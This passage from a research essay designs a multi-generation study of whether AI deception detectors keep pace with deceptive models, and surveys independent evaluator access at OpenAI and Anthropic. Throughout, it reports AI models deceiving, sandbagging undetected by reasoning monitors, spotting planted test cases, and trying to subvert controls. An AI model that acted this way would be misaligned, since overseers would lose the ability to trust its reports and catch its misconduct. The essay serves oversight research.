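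If the deceivers don't adapt to particular detectors, every detector can score the same transcripts, and five generations require 5 × 1,450 = 7,250 lies. If each deceiver practises against each detector, all 25 pairings need their own lies, for a total of 36,250. Researchers could reduce this by using full samples only for pairings that involve the frozen detector or match a deceiver and detector from the same generation. Those nine pairings would need 13,050 lies, and the other 16 could use smaller samples.

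These figures hold only if every case is independent. Lies from the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so each adds less information. If each task supplies five lies and their results have a correlation of 0.2, the study needs 1.8 times as many lies. *Represented but misread* handles a similar problem by resampling whole groups of related texts to calculate its margins of error.

### The horizontal axis

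A general capability score would track progress better than release date or model size. Release dates would give a rate of change per year, but releases are irregular, and two models from the same month can differ greatly in ability. Companies often don't disclose model size. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a good candidate. It combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and can compare models tested on different benchmarks.

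The index assumes that a model with capability C will have an expected score on a benchmark of

1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D)),

where D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. Epoch AI fixes the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty and a steeper curve.

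Near 100%, a benchmark can barely distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. In Epoch's statistical model, a capability estimate based on one benchmark score has about 2.3 times as much error when the score is 95% as when it is 50%, and about five times as much when it is 99%. Using a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates GPT-6's capability to within 0.75 points from one hypothetical score, but only to within 4 points from a score of 95%. An error that large could put two neighbouring generations of models in the wrong order. Epoch limits the problem by including a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%.

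The deception tasks can hit a ceiling too. If a detector catches every lie, z(100%) is infinite and so is d′. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measures whether people can recognize AI teammates, uses a standard correction that adds half a success and one trial. With that correction, a detector that flags 1% of honest replies and catches 500 lies out of 500 has a d′ of 5.42, while one that catches 1,450 out of 1,450 has 5.72. The difference comes entirely from the number of lies tested. The study therefore needs tasks hard enough that the best detector misses some lies, and harder spare tasks for later generations.

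*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the distances between ECI scores, like those between IQ scores, depend on modelling assumptions, so ten points at the top may not represent the same improvement as ten points at the bottom. This matters less on the horizontal axis, because stretching part of that axis can make a decline in d′ look faster or slower but can't turn it into a rise.

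A single score can also hide the ability that matters. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces it with scores for four skills, partly because most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse. The deception study should separately record how well each model reasons without writing anything down, because GPT-6 Astra's jump in that ability came with a large drop in monitorability.

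### What would count as losing, keeping pace or gaining

The updated detector's results decide the main question, and the frozen detector's results help explain them.

| Frozen d′ | Updated d′ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Falls | Deception is improving faster than detection |
| Falls | Stays level | Detection is keeping pace with better deception |
| Falls | Rises | Detection is improving faster |
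| Stays level or rises | Falls | New detectors are worse than the old one, and deception may not have improved |
| Stays level or rises | Rises | Detection is gaining, though deception may not have improved |

A frozen detector can do better on newer models, as GPT-5.5 Pro did when newer open models wrote more of their thinking down.

Researchers should choose the cut-offs before they see the results. For example, they could say that detection is losing if the updated d′ falls by at least 0.1 per generation and the whole 90% confidence interval for the slope is below zero. Detection is gaining if the reverse is true, and keeping pace if the whole interval lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Any other result leaves the question open. A change of 0.1 would move a detector that catches 80% of lies to about 77% or 83%. Requiring a narrow interval for "keeping pace" prevents researchers from concluding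 that nothing changed just because their study was too small to measure the change precisely.

### Questions for forecasters

These rules can also become forecasting questions that people can score later.

| Question | Deadline | Resolves "yes" if |
|---|---|---|
| Will anyone publish a test of at least four generations of deceivers against at least four generations of detectors? | 31 December 2027 | A public report gives the detection rate for every pairing at a false positive rate of 1% or less, with at least 500 deceptive cases per generation |
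| Will the first such study find that detection is losing? | 31 December 2028 | The updated d′ meets the rule above for losing (void if no study appears) |
| Will the first flagship model that OpenAI releases in 2027 be easier to catch sandbagging than GPT-6 Astra? | 31 December 2027 | Its system card reports that a monitor reading only the reasoning catches more than 50% of hidden sandbagging on the same dangerous-knowledge test (void if OpenAI doesn't report that test) |

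The question about OpenAI's next flagship will probably resolve first because it uses a test the company already runs. Astra's figure was below 11%, so a "yes" would mean a large recovery, but only for one company's models on one task.

Existing predictions are less precise. *Loss of Oversight*, drawing on AISI's expert interviews, forecasts that oversight will probably weaken without intervention, but it gives no date or detection rate that could prove the forecast wrong. The forecast for reasoning without a written chain of thought did include dates, but they were years too late. Forecasters should therefore give a wide range of outcomes even when the past trend looks smooth.

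A forecasting question about real incidents needs a rule for what counts as an incident. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 3 requires multiple incidents in real use with a consistent pattern. Level 2 would be a poor threshold for a forecast, because either isolated real incidents or several research findings can trigger it. The question should require an incident outside a test, described in a public account that the company or an independent investigator has confirmed.

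### Estimating what nobody caught

Even a perfect version of this study couldn't show how often models deceive people undetected in real use. It would measure how many of the lies in its own tasks the detectors missed, but companies don't know how many lies ordinary conversations contain. Several sources could still narrow the range of estimates.

An audit of randomly chosen conversations can set an upper limit on how common deception is. If auditors check 10,000 conversations and find no deception, they can be 95% confident that the rate of detectable deception is below about 0.03%. Across 100 million conversations, there could still be up to 30,000 deceptive ones. If auditors notice only half of all deception, that limit doubles to 60,000.

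Planted test cases help estimate how much a monitor misses. Suppose a company secretly adds 50 known cases of deception to its ordinary traffic and the monitor catches 45. If the monitor also catches 90 real cases, the company might estimate that there were 100 and that the monitor missed ten. This works only if real cases are as easy to catch as planted ones. A model might recognize a planted situation as a test, and designers can't include kinds of deception they haven't thought of.

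Comparing two independent searches of the same conversations can show roughly how many lies a monitor misses, without anyone having to invent lies. Suppose the monitor finds 40 cases, an audit finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The monitor found 20 of the audit's 30 cases, which suggests that it catches about two-thirds of all cases. The estimated total is therefore 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two searches found 50 different cases, so about ten remain undiscovered. But two detectors often miss the same subtle lies, in which case the true total is higher.

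Incident reports reveal kinds of deception that nobody planned to test for, but they can't show how common it is, because nobody knows how many similar incidents went unreported. The reports are more useful if outsiders can investigate the incidents. In July 2026, METR outlined what investigators should find out about a model's behaviour and what access they might need. Investigators could also run the frozen and updated detectors on an incident's records to see which, if any, would have caught it.

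### Who could run the study

University researchers and nonprofits could carry out most of this design now on models with public weights. They can train these models to deceive, fit probes to them and store old versions. But the strongest warnings about monitoring concern closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, and only their developers have full access to the weights, the written reasoning, the training records and the monitoring systems.

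Some outsiders gained part of that access in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments.

Access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to protect information that could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them. A table of detection rates reveals less about how to build a model, so a company might agree to publish more of it.

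OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work bears on different parts of the missing study:

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI | Main limit for measuring the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether their reasoning about it would be detectable | Six people working for four months |
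| METR | Misconduct during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that monitors may have missed | The first phase covers one training run, not several generations |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception and manipulation | Six weeks, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

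*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the OpenAI announcement that gives the terms for METR and Goodfire. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on another assessment of the company's monitors, after an earlier stress test. That assessment is probably the best opportunity to use planted cases. If METR kept those cases and reran them on later models and monitors, it could begin the series that the study needs.

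Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) comes closest to addressing detection, because one of its four topics is whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove developers' specific safety claims. Assessors could easily disprove a claim like "our monitor catches at least 80% of deceptive reports at a 1% false positive rate" if it were false, and a company could make the same claim for each new model.

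The assessors may not be able to publish results for the models that matter most. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that its staff can test at least one internal-only model and read raw chains of thought, but can't publish results about internal-only models. Any public trend would therefore leave out the newest models, which is a serious gap because risks can arise long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

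Critics say the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Employees could tell the assessors about blind spots that the monitoring records don't show. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

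Another forecasting question based on the pilots is whether METR or Apollo Research will publish, by 30 June 2027, a count or rate of misconduct that OpenAI's monitors missed. A published figure of zero would count as "yes" if the report gives the number of records the assessors searched, while a redacted figure would count as "no".
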